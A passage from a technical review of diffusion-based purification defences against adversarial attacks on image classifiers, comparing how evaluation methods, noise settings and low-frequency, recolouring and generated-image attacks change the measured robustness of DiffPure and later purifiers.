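The two groups' results agree closely wherever they overlap, and the ADP figures are also close to the 31.42% that Blau and colleagues obtained with real gradients. Evaluations with BPDA had overestimated the robustness of all three purifiers that Lee and Kim tested by 33 to 52 points.

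Testing with BPDA had also hidden a design mistake, because it did not show that guidance made the purifier less robust. Lee and Kim compared the guided purifier with one that had no guidance and one that used a stronger measure of similarity. Under BPDA, their accuracies were almost equal, at 75.59%, 75.23% and 74.02% respectively. When the attack used gradients through the purifier, they were 24.06%, 38.44% and 6.88%. Guidance had improved accuracy on clean images, but keeping the output close to the input also preserves more of the perturbation.

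Chen and colleagues saw something similar in DiffPure. Their attacks could not make the diffusion model produce a picture of a different class, but some of the perturbation survived, and the classifier mislabelled the purified picture. They attribute the failures to the classifier, while Kassis and colleagues attribute them to the diffusion model, which the attacker can steer. Both explanations fit a case where the purified picture still looks like a cat but the classifier labels it a dog.

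A newer purifier's scores appear to restore support for the original claim. Chen and colleagues' likelihood maximization uses a diffusion model trained without attacks, and changes each input in five steps, by no more than 8/255, to make it more probable under the model. With the larger classifier, it scored 71.68% against L-infinity attacks, 75.00% against L2 attacks and 87.50% against StAdv, compared with 87.89% on clean pictures. If these figures are right, a purifier trained without attacks can almost completely withstand attacks that displace pixels, as StAdv does.

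Their evaluation of likelihood maximization was weaker than their evaluation of DiffPure. They attacked it with BPDA because exact gradients through all five steps needed too much memory. To justify this, they compared BPDA with exact gradients on a defence that combined one such step with their diffusion-based classifier, and found 69.92% with BPDA and 69.53% with exact gradients. This supports using BPDA for one step but is little evidence that it is adequate for five. ScoreOpt, which works on a related principle, had the lowest scores in the table once Li and colleagues attacked it directly. The 87.50% for likelihood maximization should therefore be treated as provisional until the method is attacked in the same way.

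### One purification or many

All the scores so far come from purifying each attacked picture once, although DiffPure's label can change from one run to the next. Kassis and colleagues call the single try statistically invalid and prefer a stricter rule, which they share with the developers of DiffHammer, another attack on diffusion purifiers. Under this rule, the defence fails on a picture if any of N purifications leads to a wrong label:

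worst-case robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σ_j max_i A_i^(j)

S is the number of pictures, and A_i^(j) is 1 if purification i of picture j fails and 0 if it succeeds. DiffHammer considers an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly, for example at a face-recognition login. It usually sets N to 10, on the assumption that the system would block the account after 10 attempts.

The rule for counting a picture as robust can matter more than the choice of attack. Suppose an attacked picture fails in 5% of purifications. It will nearly always pass a single try, but it has only a 60% chance of surviving ten. If single-try accuracy on a test set is 46%, worst-of-ten accuracy could be anywhere from 0.04%, if every picture is equally likely to fail, to 46%, if each picture either always fails or never does.

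Kassis and colleagues fixed the faults they had found in earlier gradients, applied the stricter rule, and reported robustness below 17.19%. Some of the difference between this figure and the 46% in the first table, possibly most of it, comes from the change in counting rather than from a better attack.

Their criticism of the single try is also too strong. One purification is a poor guide to any particular picture, but averaging over 512 pictures gives a fair estimate of how often the system is right when the attacker has one chance. It doesn't measure how many pictures an attacker could break by trying repeatedly, which depends on where the system is used.

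Many systems limit retries, but some don't. A login page can lock an account, and an attacker who has to print a sticker or upload a document under a real name has few chances. Kassis and colleagues point out that filters for spam, phishing and child-abuse imagery keep no record of who has tried what, so an attacker can resubmit indefinitely. The purifier could derive its noise from the picture itself, so that resubmitting the same file would always give the same result, but an attacker could get new noise by changing one pixel slightly.

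The stricter rule can count failures that the attacker didn't cause, because a random purifier sometimes mislabels pictures that nobody has attacked. A clean picture that fails in 1% of runs has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten. Kassis and colleagues describe applying the check at every step of the attack, which gives each picture more chances to fail. Over 100 steps with ten purifications each, a picture with a constant failure rate of 0.5% would almost certainly fail at least once. To isolate the attacker's contribution, a tester would need to report results for unattacked pictures under the same rule.

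Kassis and colleagues' remedy is to purify several copies of each picture, classify them all and return the most common label. This makes repeated attempts much less effective when purification usually works, but it doesn't help with pictures that fail more often than not. If one purification of an attacked picture fails 10% of the time, an attacker with ten tries has a 65% chance of succeeding. A vote among eleven copies cuts that chance to about 0.3%. But if the attack has already pushed the failure rate to 60%, and the wrong votes all go to one class, voting raises it to 75%.

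This would explain two findings that seem to conflict. Kassis and colleagues report that voting gave a partial but meaningful gain in robustness. Lee and Kim had tried up to 40 purifications per picture and found that accuracy on clean pictures rose, by 8.17 points at their higher noise setting, while accuracy under attack stayed about the same. They gave the attacker only one try, so voting had no repeated attempts to defend against.

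Voting is also slow. Li and colleagues timed the original 100-step DiffPure at 4.42 seconds for one CIFAR-10 picture on a consumer graphics card, so processing eleven copies in turn would take about 49 seconds. Kassis and colleagues attribute the remaining protection to the amount of randomness, not to purification making the images natural again. They found that smooth perturbations spread over many pixels defeat even the vote.

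### How evenly the scores fell

Stronger attacks changed the measured accuracy by very different amounts depending on the attack type. With the larger classifier, L-infinity accuracy fell by 20 to 27 points, depending on the study. Against L2 attacks of size 0.5, the change ranged from a two-point rise to a 15-point fall across both classifiers. Against StAdv, accuracy fell by 42 points. The stronger attacks caused errors on roughly a third of the images that had withstood the earlier L-infinity attacks, at most a fifth for L2, and three quarters for StAdv.

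DiffPure's similar accuracy against L-infinity and L2 attacks in the original evaluation seems to have come partly from the use of AutoAttack. Using full gradients, Li and colleagues found that five-step DiffPure kept 62.70% accuracy against L-infinity AutoAttack and 63.87% against L2 AutoAttack of size 1. Under PGD, the accuracies were 42.2% and 60.8%. The two nearly equal scores in Nie and colleagues' comparison, 70.0% and 70.9%, probably had a similar cause.

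The corrected scores roughly follow the Euclidean length of the change, falling as it grows. DiffPure scores 64% to 83% against an L2 attack of 0.5, about 61% against an L2 attack of 1, and about 46% against an L-infinity attack of 8/255, whose length can reach 1.74. Displacing the pixels can produce much longer changes and reduces the score to 13%. Li and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100 fit the same pattern. DiffPure scored 58.4% against L2 attacks of 2 and 22.2% against L-infinity attacks of 4/255, which can reach a length of 6.1. The pattern is only approximate because the networks and settings vary, but it is consistent with a defence that relies on Gaussian noise. It does not show that the defence works equally well against every form of attack.

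Whether DiffPure still generalises better than adversarial training depends on which attacks are tested. Li and colleagues compared it with four networks trained only on L-infinity attacks. Against L1 attacks of size 12, those networks scored between 8% and 12%, while DiffPure scored 44.3%. Against L2 attacks of size 1, they scored between 28% and 32%, while DiffPure scored 60.8%. DiffPure's advantage across norms therefore held under a much stronger attack than the one used in the evaluation that first suggested it.

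Chen and colleagues used a smaller L2 budget (0.5) and replaced L1 with StAdv, and the ranking reversed. DiffPure averaged 43.35% accuracy over the three attacks, while the five adversarially trained networks averaged between 44.27% and 50.26%, with perceptual adversarial training the highest. Against an attacker free to choose among the three attacks, DiffPure's accuracy would be at most 12.89%, below the range of 19.5% to 55.0% that its original scores allowed.

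## Attacks outside the norm bounds

Most of the attacks that lowered DiffPure's scores changed each colour value separately by a small amount. The result looks like the fine-grained noise that a diffusion model learns to remove. An attacker can also darken a patch of sky, soften an edge or generate a new picture. StAdv, which warps the image, had already lowered DiffPure's score to about 13%.

### Why smooth changes should survive

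Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the frame (low frequencies) to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, but photographs are strongest at low ones. Increasing noise therefore hides the texture of a horse's coat long before it hides the horse's outline. The denoiser has to generate new texture, which replaces both the original texture and the attacker's fine detail. But it can recover the outline from the noisy picture, along with anything the attacker added at the same scale.

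The best linear denoiser shows this effect in numbers. It multiplies each pattern by

S / (S + σ²)

where S is the pattern's average squared strength in natural pictures and σ² is the variance of the noise. The attacker's contribution to that pattern shrinks by the same factor. Where S is 100 times σ², 99% of the contribution survives, and where S is a tenth of σ², only 9% does. A diffusion network is not linear, so the formula is only a guide to how it behaves.

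Averaging over a region gives the same answer. At t\* = 0.125, the noise in a single colour value has a standard deviation of about 55/255. This falls to about 7/255 when the noise is averaged over an 8-by-8 block, and to 1.7/255 over a whole CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who shifts every pixel in the block by the usual 8/255 in the same direction moves the block's average by slightly more than the noise in that average.

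Smooth changes have an advantage because the denoiser keeps more of them and because they can have a greater Euclidean length before people notice them. The noise does not add to this advantage, since how well it hides a change depends only on the change's Euclidean length.

This reasoning predicts a weakness but not a complete failure. The perturbations in the web-shop tests were also smooth, yet a purifier that added enough noise stopped most of them when the attacker did not expect purification.

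### A low-frequency attack on DiffPure

Kassis and colleagues designed an attack around this weakness. They adapted it from UnMarker, which two of them had developed to erase hidden watermarks from pictures. The attack passes the picture through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own weights, which the attacker adjusts by gradient descent. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, so a blur strong enough to change the label would ruin the picture. The filters also give less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, which keeps edges sharp.

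The attacker can also add a perturbation δ before the filters, which then spread it over the surrounding pixels. If F stands for the chain of filters, the adversarial picture is x_a = F(x + δ), and the attacker minimises

ℓ(x_a) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x_a) − 0.05, 0)

The term ℓ falls as purified copies of x_a move towards a wrong label. LPIPS is a learned measure of visual difference, also used in perceptual adversarial training. The second term is zero while LPIPS stays within 0.05. Above that limit, the constant c (10⁸ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁴ on ImageNet) makes the penalty far outweigh ℓ, and the attack discards any image that still exceeds the limit.

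This is an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker averages exact gradients through the purifier over 128 runs. The defence is also stronger than usual, taking a majority vote among 128 purified copies of each CIFAR-10 picture or eight of each ImageNet one. The table compares the results with those of AutoAttack under the same vote, at L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. GDMP is the guided purifier. Each score is a percentage of 256 pictures.

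| Purifier and classifier | Dataset | Clean pictures | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.19 | 47.72 | 3.13 |
| GDMP, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.19 | 32.81 | 0.39 |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 77.02 | 29.69 | 0.00 |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 77.34 | 32.81 | 0.00 |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | ImageNet | 75.00 | 32.83 | 0.39 |

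Kassis and colleagues tested ten combinations of purifier, classifier and dataset, and the defence's best score was the 3.13% in the table (8 of 256 pictures). Voting had protected between a third and a half of the CIFAR-10 pictures against AutoAttack, but it protected almost none against the low-frequency attack. The low-frequency attack must therefore have made most purifications fail.

The ImageNet scores may be slightly too low. The attack stops as soon as the majority vote over one batch of purified copies is wrong, and with only eight copies in a batch, an image that is usually classified correctly can be misclassified by chance. But Kassis and colleagues also stopped AutoAttack at its first success, so the stopping rule cannot explain a fall from about 30% to zero. Chance matters much less on CIFAR-10, where each majority is taken over 128 votes.

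The result doesn't favor adversarial training either. Under the same attack, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, apparently with DiffPure in front of it, had an accuracy of 0.78%, compared with 2.73% for an ordinary classifier of the same design behind DiffPure.

### Whether the perceptual limit is too generous

One possible objection is that the two attacks in the table had different budgets. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 caps the change to each colour value, which an LPIPS limit of 0.05 does not. Kassis and colleagues write that smooth changes "allow larger perturbations". DiffPure's corrected scores fell as the Euclidean length of the change grew, so a large enough perturbation might have defeated it even without being smooth.

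The threshold is fairly strict compared with earlier work. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their perceptual defence at a limit of 0.5, but they took the square root of the summed squared differences, which standard LPIPS does not. Their limit therefore corresponds to roughly 0.25 on the usual scale, five times the limit here. This conversion is rough because the two groups measured distance with different networks and standard LPIPS also weights the differences. The limit also seems to have constrained the attacker. On CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues had to replace UnMarker's large filters with smaller ones (3 to 7 pixels wide) because the large ones kept exceeding the limit.

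However, their claim that the threshold guarantees imperceptibility is too strong. They took the value from earlier studies and did not test it with human viewers on these pictures. LPIPS is also a neural network, and the attacker optimises against it, so the attack may find changes that a person would notice but LPIPS scores as small. Kassis and colleagues had raised the same objection to purifiers. They do print sample pictures for inspection, in several cases beside AutoAttack's.

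The comparison changes both the size and the smoothness of the perturbation, so it cannot show which one defeats DiffPure. A low-frequency attack limited to 8/255 would separate the two effects. This confound matters less for the claim that DiffPure defends against unseen attacks, because a real attacker cares whether people notice the change, not whether it stays within an L-infinity bound.

Kassis and colleagues also found that StAdv, a displacement attack, could defeat the majority vote with its default settings. The distortion was hard to see on CIFAR-10 but visible on ImageNet, where the attack failed with gentler settings. Purification therefore seems to keep StAdv from succeeding on large images without visible distortion.

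### Two purifiers that withstood it

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 with a different diffusion model. Their own purifier, TARO, denoises the picture at two or more noise levels and combines the results. With two levels, it computes a coarse estimate u_c from a very noisy copy and a fine estimate u_f from a less noisy one. It then moves the picture towards

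u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and repeats the process, usually 20 times. The coarse estimate suppresses more of the perturbation, and the fine one preserves more of the object. With γ above 1, the target goes beyond the fine estimate, which restores detail that the coarse one lost.

In this basic form, TARO learns only from clean pictures. A hybrid called TARO-2-AA adds a second network from AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same two researchers. This network learned from adversarial examples what perturbations usually look like, and it helps detect whether the difference between the received and purified pictures resembles an attack.

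The next table gives accuracy in percent, from three trials of 64 images each. In the transfer version, Wesego and Rooshenas optimised the images against their DiffPure variant and then ran them through the other purifiers.

| Purifier | Learned from attacks | Attack aimed at this purifier | Attack aimed at the DiffPure variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | No | 0.0 | – |
| DiffPure variant | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
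| AAOpt | Yes | 85.41 | 93.2 |
| TARO-2-AA | Yes | 90.10 | 94.7 |

The zeros support the original finding, since a second group obtained them with a different diffusion model. They do not replicate it exactly, because the table of settings gives no perceptual budget for this attack.

No purifier in the table both learned only from clean images and withstood the low-frequency attack. The two defenses that withstood it learned from adversarial examples, so neither is a generative purifier in the sense of the original claim. The basic TARO is such a purifier, but it is missing from the results, even though Wesego and Rooshenas list the settings they used for it against this attack.

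The high scores are also provisional. The attack that made the DiffPure variant mislabel every picture lowered TARO-2-AA's accuracy by less than three points, from 92.88% on clean pictures with the same settings. TARO-2-AA could be robust, or the attack could have used a poor gradient. It is easy to attack a purifier that optimises the picture in a loop too weakly, because standard software drops part of the gradient unless the tester sets it to keep that part. Wesego and Rooshenas demonstrate this on CLIPure, another purifier of this type. Its two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% against AutoAttack, and both fell to 0.0% when the attack used the full gradient. For their own purifiers, they used a one-step approximation of the gradient in most PGD tests and the full gradient in an AutoAttack test, but they do not specify which one the low-frequency attack used.

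The basic TARO's accuracy against L-infinity attacks of 8/255 fell from 88.27% with the approximate gradient to 71.09% in the AutoAttack test with the full gradient. TARO-2-AA scored 86.91% and 87.50% in the same tests. The full-gradient figures come from only 128 images, but the 16-point gap between the two purifiers is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that much of TARO-2-AA's robustness comes from its training on attacks.

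The basic version also needed tuning for each threat model. It scored only 69.21% against L2 attacks of 0.5, even though L-infinity attacks of 8/255 can move an image farther in L2 distance. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that L2 attacks produce smoother, more widely spread distortions, which would fit the frequency argument, but they did not measure this. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two estimates raised the score to 88.99%. In a separate comparison, a single setting with this penalty scored 87.82% against L-infinity attacks and 89.05% against L2 attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas found that setting by running both attacks with the approximate gradient.

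The transfer results help answer the objection about budget size. The pictures fooled the DiffPure variant every time, but after TARO-2-AA purified them, the classifier labelled 94.7% correctly. The attack had therefore not erased the object or turned it into something else, though a viewer might still have noticed the changes.

They also show that a smooth perturbation, like a conventional one, has to suit the particular denoising process to survive purification.

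### Attacks on a picture's frequencies

*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict those of DiffBreak. Its attacks use the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into wave patterns. Each pattern has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The attacker multiplies the magnitudes, shifts the phases, adds to the pixel values or does all three. The attack doesn't cap the size of the change, but penalizes it in proportion to its L2 norm.

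Amerehi and Healy ran these attacks on three ImageNet classifiers and then applied diffusion purification at t\* = 0.15, following DiffPure's set-up. The table gives the range of accuracy (in percent) across five attacks: pixel, magnitude, phase, magnitude with phase, and all three together.

| Classifier | Attacked, no purifier | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0–13.0 | 70.1 | 64.3–67.1 |
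| ViT-B-16 | 0.1–1.9 | 76.0 | 74.5–75.0 |
| Swin-B | 0.0–0.1 | 78.8 | 77.3–77.4 |

Purification undid nearly all the damage. The distortions were mostly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at middle and low frequencies for ViT-B-16 and Swin-B. The purifier lost less than two points with ViT-B-16 and Swin-B, which suggests that low-frequency changes do not always survive purification.

These attacks were not adaptive, because the attacker optimised a loss that included only the classifier and so did not account for the purifier. Transferred AutoAttack images had also done no measurable damage to DiffPure, while adaptive attacks had.

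The perturbations were also very small, because the penalty on their length was heavy. Amerehi and Healy magnify them twentyfold to make them visible in print. Adding more noise made little difference for two of the classifiers. When t\* rose from 0.1 to 0.125, average accuracy on attacked pictures went from 74.3% to 74.8% for ViT-B-16 and from 79.4% to 78.7% for Swin-B. More noise should have helped if the perturbations had been surviving the purifier, so they were probably fragile enough that almost any redrawing broke them.

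Amerehi and Healy also compare purification with adversarially trained networks. Averaged over the five attacks, the purified ResNet-50 scored 66.2% and the adversarially trained one 39.5%. For ViT-B-16, the scores were 74.6% and 64.3%. The comparison seems to give the purifier an advantage, because an attack on an adversarially trained network is computed against the whole defence, while an attack on only the classifier behind a purifier is computed without the purifier.

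The results are good evidence that a purifier stops small spectral perturbations from an attacker who does not expect one. They do not conflict with DiffBreak's results, because its attacker knew about the purifier and had a perturbation budget based on appearance.

### Pictures generated from scratch

Some attackers generate a new image instead of altering an existing one. AdvDiff steers a diffusion model while it generates an image of, say, a frog, so that the classifier labels the result as something else. Researchers call such images unrestricted adversarial examples because there is no original to stay close to.

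Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, proposed a purifier that should handle both these pictures and ordinary perturbations. It first blurs the picture slightly (on CIFAR-10, by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels). A diffusion model for enlarging low-resolution pictures then rebuilds the detail in 15 steps. The purification itself computes no gradients, which makes it fast. In a second version, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model using adversarial examples. They tested both versions and four earlier purifiers on AdvDiff pictures in the CIFAR-10 classes, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier.

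| Purifier | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under AdvDiff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 95.42 | 21.56 |
| MimicDiffusion | 96.21 | 23.23 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 95.29 | 24.94 |
| GDMP | 95.86 | 26.68 |
| Gradient-free | 96.80 | 33.97 |
| Gradient-free, fine-tuned on attacks | 96.92 | 37.66 |

The gradient-free purifier beat DiffPure by 12 points without learning from attacks, but it still failed on about two pictures in three.

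The low scores are expected because purification moves images toward the distribution of natural images, and these images came from a generator trained to produce natural ones. Dai and colleagues made them with a published CIFAR-10 model from the same source as DiffPure's, so the purifier should change them little. Athalye and colleagues' adversarial digits had exploited the same weakness in Defense-GAN.

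It is unclear whether this attack was adaptive. Dai and colleagues define an unrestricted example as a generated picture that fools the classifier, without mentioning a purifier. If they ran AdvDiff on the classifier alone, DiffPure failed on nearly four in five pictures from an attack that did not account for it. That would be much worse than its results against transferred AutoAttack, and an attacker who knew about the purifier could do at least as well. If they ran AdvDiff through each purifier, the scores are for adaptive attacks, and DiffPure's is somewhat higher than its corrected StAdv score.

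The labels of the generated pictures are also uncertain. A perturbed photograph of a frog can be labelled from the original, but a generated picture's only label is the class the attacker requested. If the attacker steers the generator away from pictures that the classifier labels as frogs, the result may not look like a frog to people either, and the classifier's "error" would then be correct. Accuracy without attack was above 95% for every purifier, so the generator is usually reliable when there is no attack, but people would have to judge the attacked pictures to establish how many still show the requested class.

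The gradient-free purifier reportedly kept 80.86% accuracy against ordinary perturbations (PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255), compared with 46.84% for DiffPure. Dai and colleagues describe the test as white-box, but they left the blurring stage out of the attack because their code could not pass gradients through it. That stage averages four pixels, an operation with a simple, exact gradient that a determined attacker would include.

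Missing gradients can make a purifier seem much more robust than it is. MimicDiffusion, a related purifier, generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%. After Kassis and colleagues restored the gradients that run through the guidance, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 25.78%, even with a majority vote.

The gradient-free design may also defend poorly against smooth attacks. It keeps whatever remains after blurring and replaces the rest, so it removes the fine detail that conventional attacks rely on but preserves broader changes.

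### Recolouring, patches and natural damage

The same reasoning applies to colour. A slight tint over a whole CIFAR-10 picture is the smoothest possible change. At t\* = 0.125, a shift of 8/255 in one colour channel is nearly five times larger than the noise in that channel's average. Photographs also vary naturally in tint, so there is no reason to expect a denoiser to remove it. Neither Nie and colleagues' evaluation nor Chen and colleagues' re-evaluation included recolouring attacks.

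In a patch attack, an attacker who controls a five-by-five square of a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 colour values by any amount, giving a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 8.7. Noise weak enough to leave the object recognisable cannot hide a change that large. Only an adaptive test could show whether a purifier would still replace the patch with something harmless or keep it as part of the scene, like a sticker.

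Natural damage is easier to test, and purifiers often handle it well, as Blau and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C. Wesego and Rooshenas tested the basic TARO on five types of damage, using a WideResNet-70-16 and the same TARO settings as in their PGD tests. The table shows scores, in percent, for an undefended classifier and two purifiers trained only on clean images.

| Type of damage | No purifier | ScoreOpt | TARO-2 |
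|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.6 | 79.8 | 92.0 |
| JPEG compression | 75.8 | 86.1 | 90.5 |
| Snow | 83.5 | 82.7 | 87.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 82.9 | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Brightness | 93.8 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
| Average | 76.3 | 83.3 | 89.1 |

TARO-2 raised the average by 12.8 points, but 9.3 of those came from Gaussian noise alone, which diffusion models train on. Neither purifier improved accuracy on brightened pictures, and ScoreOpt also lowered it for snow and elastic distortion. These results fit the argument about frequencies, because purification helped most against fine-grained damage.

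Good results on damaged pictures are weak evidence of robustness to similar attacks. The CIFAR-10-C software applies each type of damage by a fixed procedure that doesn't depend on the classifier, while an attacker searches for the version that does the most harm. The difference can be large for colour changes. The undefended classifier in this table labelled 93.8% of brightened pictures correctly, while the undefended network in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests labelled only 0.4% correctly when the ReColorAdv attack changed the colours.

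## Controlled comparisons: where the robustness comes from

DiffPure adds noise to a picture, then removes the noise along a random path using a network trained only on clean pictures. Its developers credit the breadth of its defense to the clean training. Testing this requires changing one of these elements while holding the others fixed. Several groups have done so, often while trying to build a better purifier.

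### The amount of noise

Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at a range of timesteps. Under each threat model, accuracy rose and then fell as the timestep increased, but it peaked at a different timestep, t\*. For StAdv, t\* was 0.15. The paper's tables give 0.1 for L-infinity and 0.075 for L2, but its text swaps these two values. The tables are probably right, because Nie and colleagues infer from the three peaks that StAdv changes the image most and the L2 attack least, which follows only if the L2 attack has the lowest t\*. That order also fits the maximum Euclidean lengths of the two norm-bounded perturbations (1.74 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2).

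Small increases in t\* add a lot of noise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise's standard deviation relative to the image is about 0.13 at t\* = 0.075, 0.17 at 0.1 and 0.26 at 0.15. The best setting for StAdv therefore uses twice as much noise as the best setting for the L2 attack. Nie and colleagues used t\* values up to 0.5 on large photographs of faces attacked at 16/255.

To locate such a peak, a defender makes adversarial images, purifies them at several settings and keeps the setting that yields the most correct labels. Adversarial training does much the same with millions of weights instead of one number. A single number can encode the size of a perturbation, though not its pattern, and size is a large part of what a threat model specifies. This gives weight to Lee and Kim's objection about validating a purifier's settings, because the defender uses the attack to choose t\* even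 though training left it out.

A weak attack can also lead the defender to choose the wrong setting. Nie and colleagues tuned DiffPure with adjoint gradients, which later work found inadequate, and settled on a t\* of about 0.1 for L-infinity attacks. With these gradients, DiffPure looked more robust than it was, and the benefit of a higher t\* was missed. When Lee and Kim backpropagated directly through a purifier with five denoising steps, robust accuracy kept rising until t\* reached 0.2. Li and colleagues saw the same trend with full gradients. Raising t\* from 0.1 to 0.15 in their five-step DiffPure increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%.

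Lee and Kim built their own purifier through tuning alone, taking ordinary pretrained diffusion models and searching extensively for the settings with the highest robust accuracy. The purifier processes each picture eight times. On CIFAR-10, the first four rounds each add 30 steps of noise (out of 1,000), the next two add 50 each, and the last two add 125 each. The last two rounds each use 200 steps on ImageNet and 80 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The system then takes a vote among ten such runs.

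With the smaller classifier, this raised accuracy against L-infinity attacks from DiffPure's 46.84% to 55.82% on CIFAR-10, and from 34.30% to 49.65% on SVHN. No network was trained on attacks, but the schedule was chosen using knowledge of the attack. The CIFAR-10 schedule also raised accuracy against L2 attacks of size 0.5 from 79.45% to 83.59%, so settings found largely with L-infinity attacks can help against another norm.

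Noise settings that work against adversarial attacks may not help against other kinds of change. Blau and colleagues had to reduce the noise to handle accidental damage such as blur and snow. A defender who doesn't know whether to expect attacks or accidental damage therefore has no single setting that is best for both.

### Random and deterministic denoising

Nie and colleagues also varied how the network removes the noise. Deterministic denoising adds no randomness after the first noising step. With the same t\* of 0.1 and nearly the same accuracy on clean pictures, DiffPure scored 70.64% with random denoising and 39.86% with deterministic denoising. Langevin sampling, which is random but uses only the network's estimate for noise-free pictures, scored 38.54%. All three versions use the same clean-trained network, so clean training can't explain why the first scored over 30 points higher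 than the others.

Nie and colleagues argue that randomness makes the purifier harder to attack. Randomness did make it harder for their own attack to succeed, but the advantage shrank when testers used better gradients. The table compares the robust accuracy (in percent) of the two kinds of denoising on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks of 8/255.

| Tester | Attack | Denoising steps | t\* | Random | Deterministic |
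|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Full process | 0.1 | 70.64 | 39.86 |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, full gradients | 100 | 0.1 | 45.83 | 41.21 |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, full gradients | 10 | 0.1 | 41.02 | 41.02 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, direct gradients | 5 | 0.1 | 44.77 | 37.15 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, direct gradients | 5 | 0.2 | 50.43 | 51.29 |

At t\* = 0.1, the deterministic scores stay close to 40% whoever runs the attack, while the random scores drop by about 25 points or more. Most of the original 31-point gap therefore came from an attack that could cope with one version and not the other. What remains is a gap of five to eight points in two of the comparisons at 0.1, and none at 0.2. (The table leaves out Li and colleagues' five-step random version, which mislabelled nearly a third of clean pictures.)

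The attack works almost as well without copying the random path. Lee and Kim attacked the random five-step purifier with gradients from the deterministic one, and accuracy was 46.68%, two points higher than with the matching gradients.

The deterministic versions in these comparisons still start by adding fresh Gaussian noise, so some randomness remains. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further by giving the attacker the exact noise that the defence will draw, and robustness fell sharply. The paper concludes that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness to avoid the most effective attack directions, and that their ability to remove a perturbation may be limited.

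No real attacker would know the noise in advance, so this test doesn't lower the accuracy a defender can expect in use, but it does help locate the source of the robustness. A perturbation of any shape has to survive many possible draws of the noise, and that obstacle would exist even if the denoiser had learned little about natural pictures. A July 2026 study of how purification changes a model's responses is consistent with this. It found that purifiers rarely restored the original response and more often smoothed or redirected the perturbation. If that holds generally, purification projects an attacked picture back to its clean original in only a minority of cases.

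### The classifier behind the purifier

An adversarially trained classifier should do at least as well behind a purifier as it does alone if the purifier removes most of the perturbation. Nie and colleagues reported that the combination beat either defence used separately. Lee and Kim repeated the test with direct gradients and found that adding the purifier made the classifier less robust. A network trained with TRADES scored 55.32% alone, 54.02% behind a purifier at t\* = 0.1 and 51.52% at 0.2. A stronger adversarially trained network fell from 69.03% alone to 58.24% at 0.1 and 52.97% at 0.2.

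The first loss at 0.1 is small enough to be noise, but the others are not, so purification here did net harm to a classifier that already had some protection. The purifier probably removes detail that the robust classifier needs and gives the attacker another network to exploit.

The choice of ordinary classifier also affects robustness. When Li and colleagues put the same kind of purifier in front of a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy was 25.0%, compared with 42.2% with a large WideResNet. A defender can attach a purifier to any classifier without retraining, as its advocates say, but can't assume that the robust accuracy measured with one classifier will hold for another.

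### A denoiser trained on one attack

The most direct test of clean-only training is to train the purifier on adversarial images too and compare the results. ADBM, a purifier by Li and colleagues, comes close to this. It uses DiffPure's procedure but fine-tunes the diffusion model on adversarial images.

An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise ε in a noisy clean picture. In ADBM's training, the picture also contains an adversarial perturbation d, and the network has to predict

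ε + c_t · d, where c_t = α_T √(1 − α_t) / ((1 − α_T) √α_t)

Here T is the timestep at which purification starts, and α is defined as in DiffPure's noising formula. Subtracting a perfect prediction at T would remove both the noise and the whole perturbation. As t falls to zero, the weight c_t and the share of d in the training inputs both shrink to zero, but the share of d shrinks faster.

Li and colleagues produce d by taking three PGD steps within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each step raises the classifier's loss on the denoised picture, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. They draw one timestep and one sample of Gaussian noise per training step and use them for both the attack and the weight update, so they don't have to average over many draws. The fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

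They also prove that if the training loss is at most δ, one-step purification returns a picture whose expected squared distance from the clean one is at most δ(1 − α_T)T/α_T. Unlike Nie and colleagues' bound, this one can reach zero. But δ is the loss on the perturbation in question, and low loss on L-infinity training attacks doesn't guarantee low loss on a displacement or a recolouring. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect protection against unseen attacks, and evidence of such protection has to come from tests.

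The next table gives the results of those tests in percent. Li and colleagues reran DiffPure instead of copying its 2022 scores, with the same noise and the same five deterministic steps as ADBM. For each dataset, the L-infinity training rows show the adversarially trained classifier with the best L-infinity score. Attack budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity, 12 for L1 and 1 for L2 on the two small-image datasets, and 4/255, 75 and 2 on ImageNet-100.

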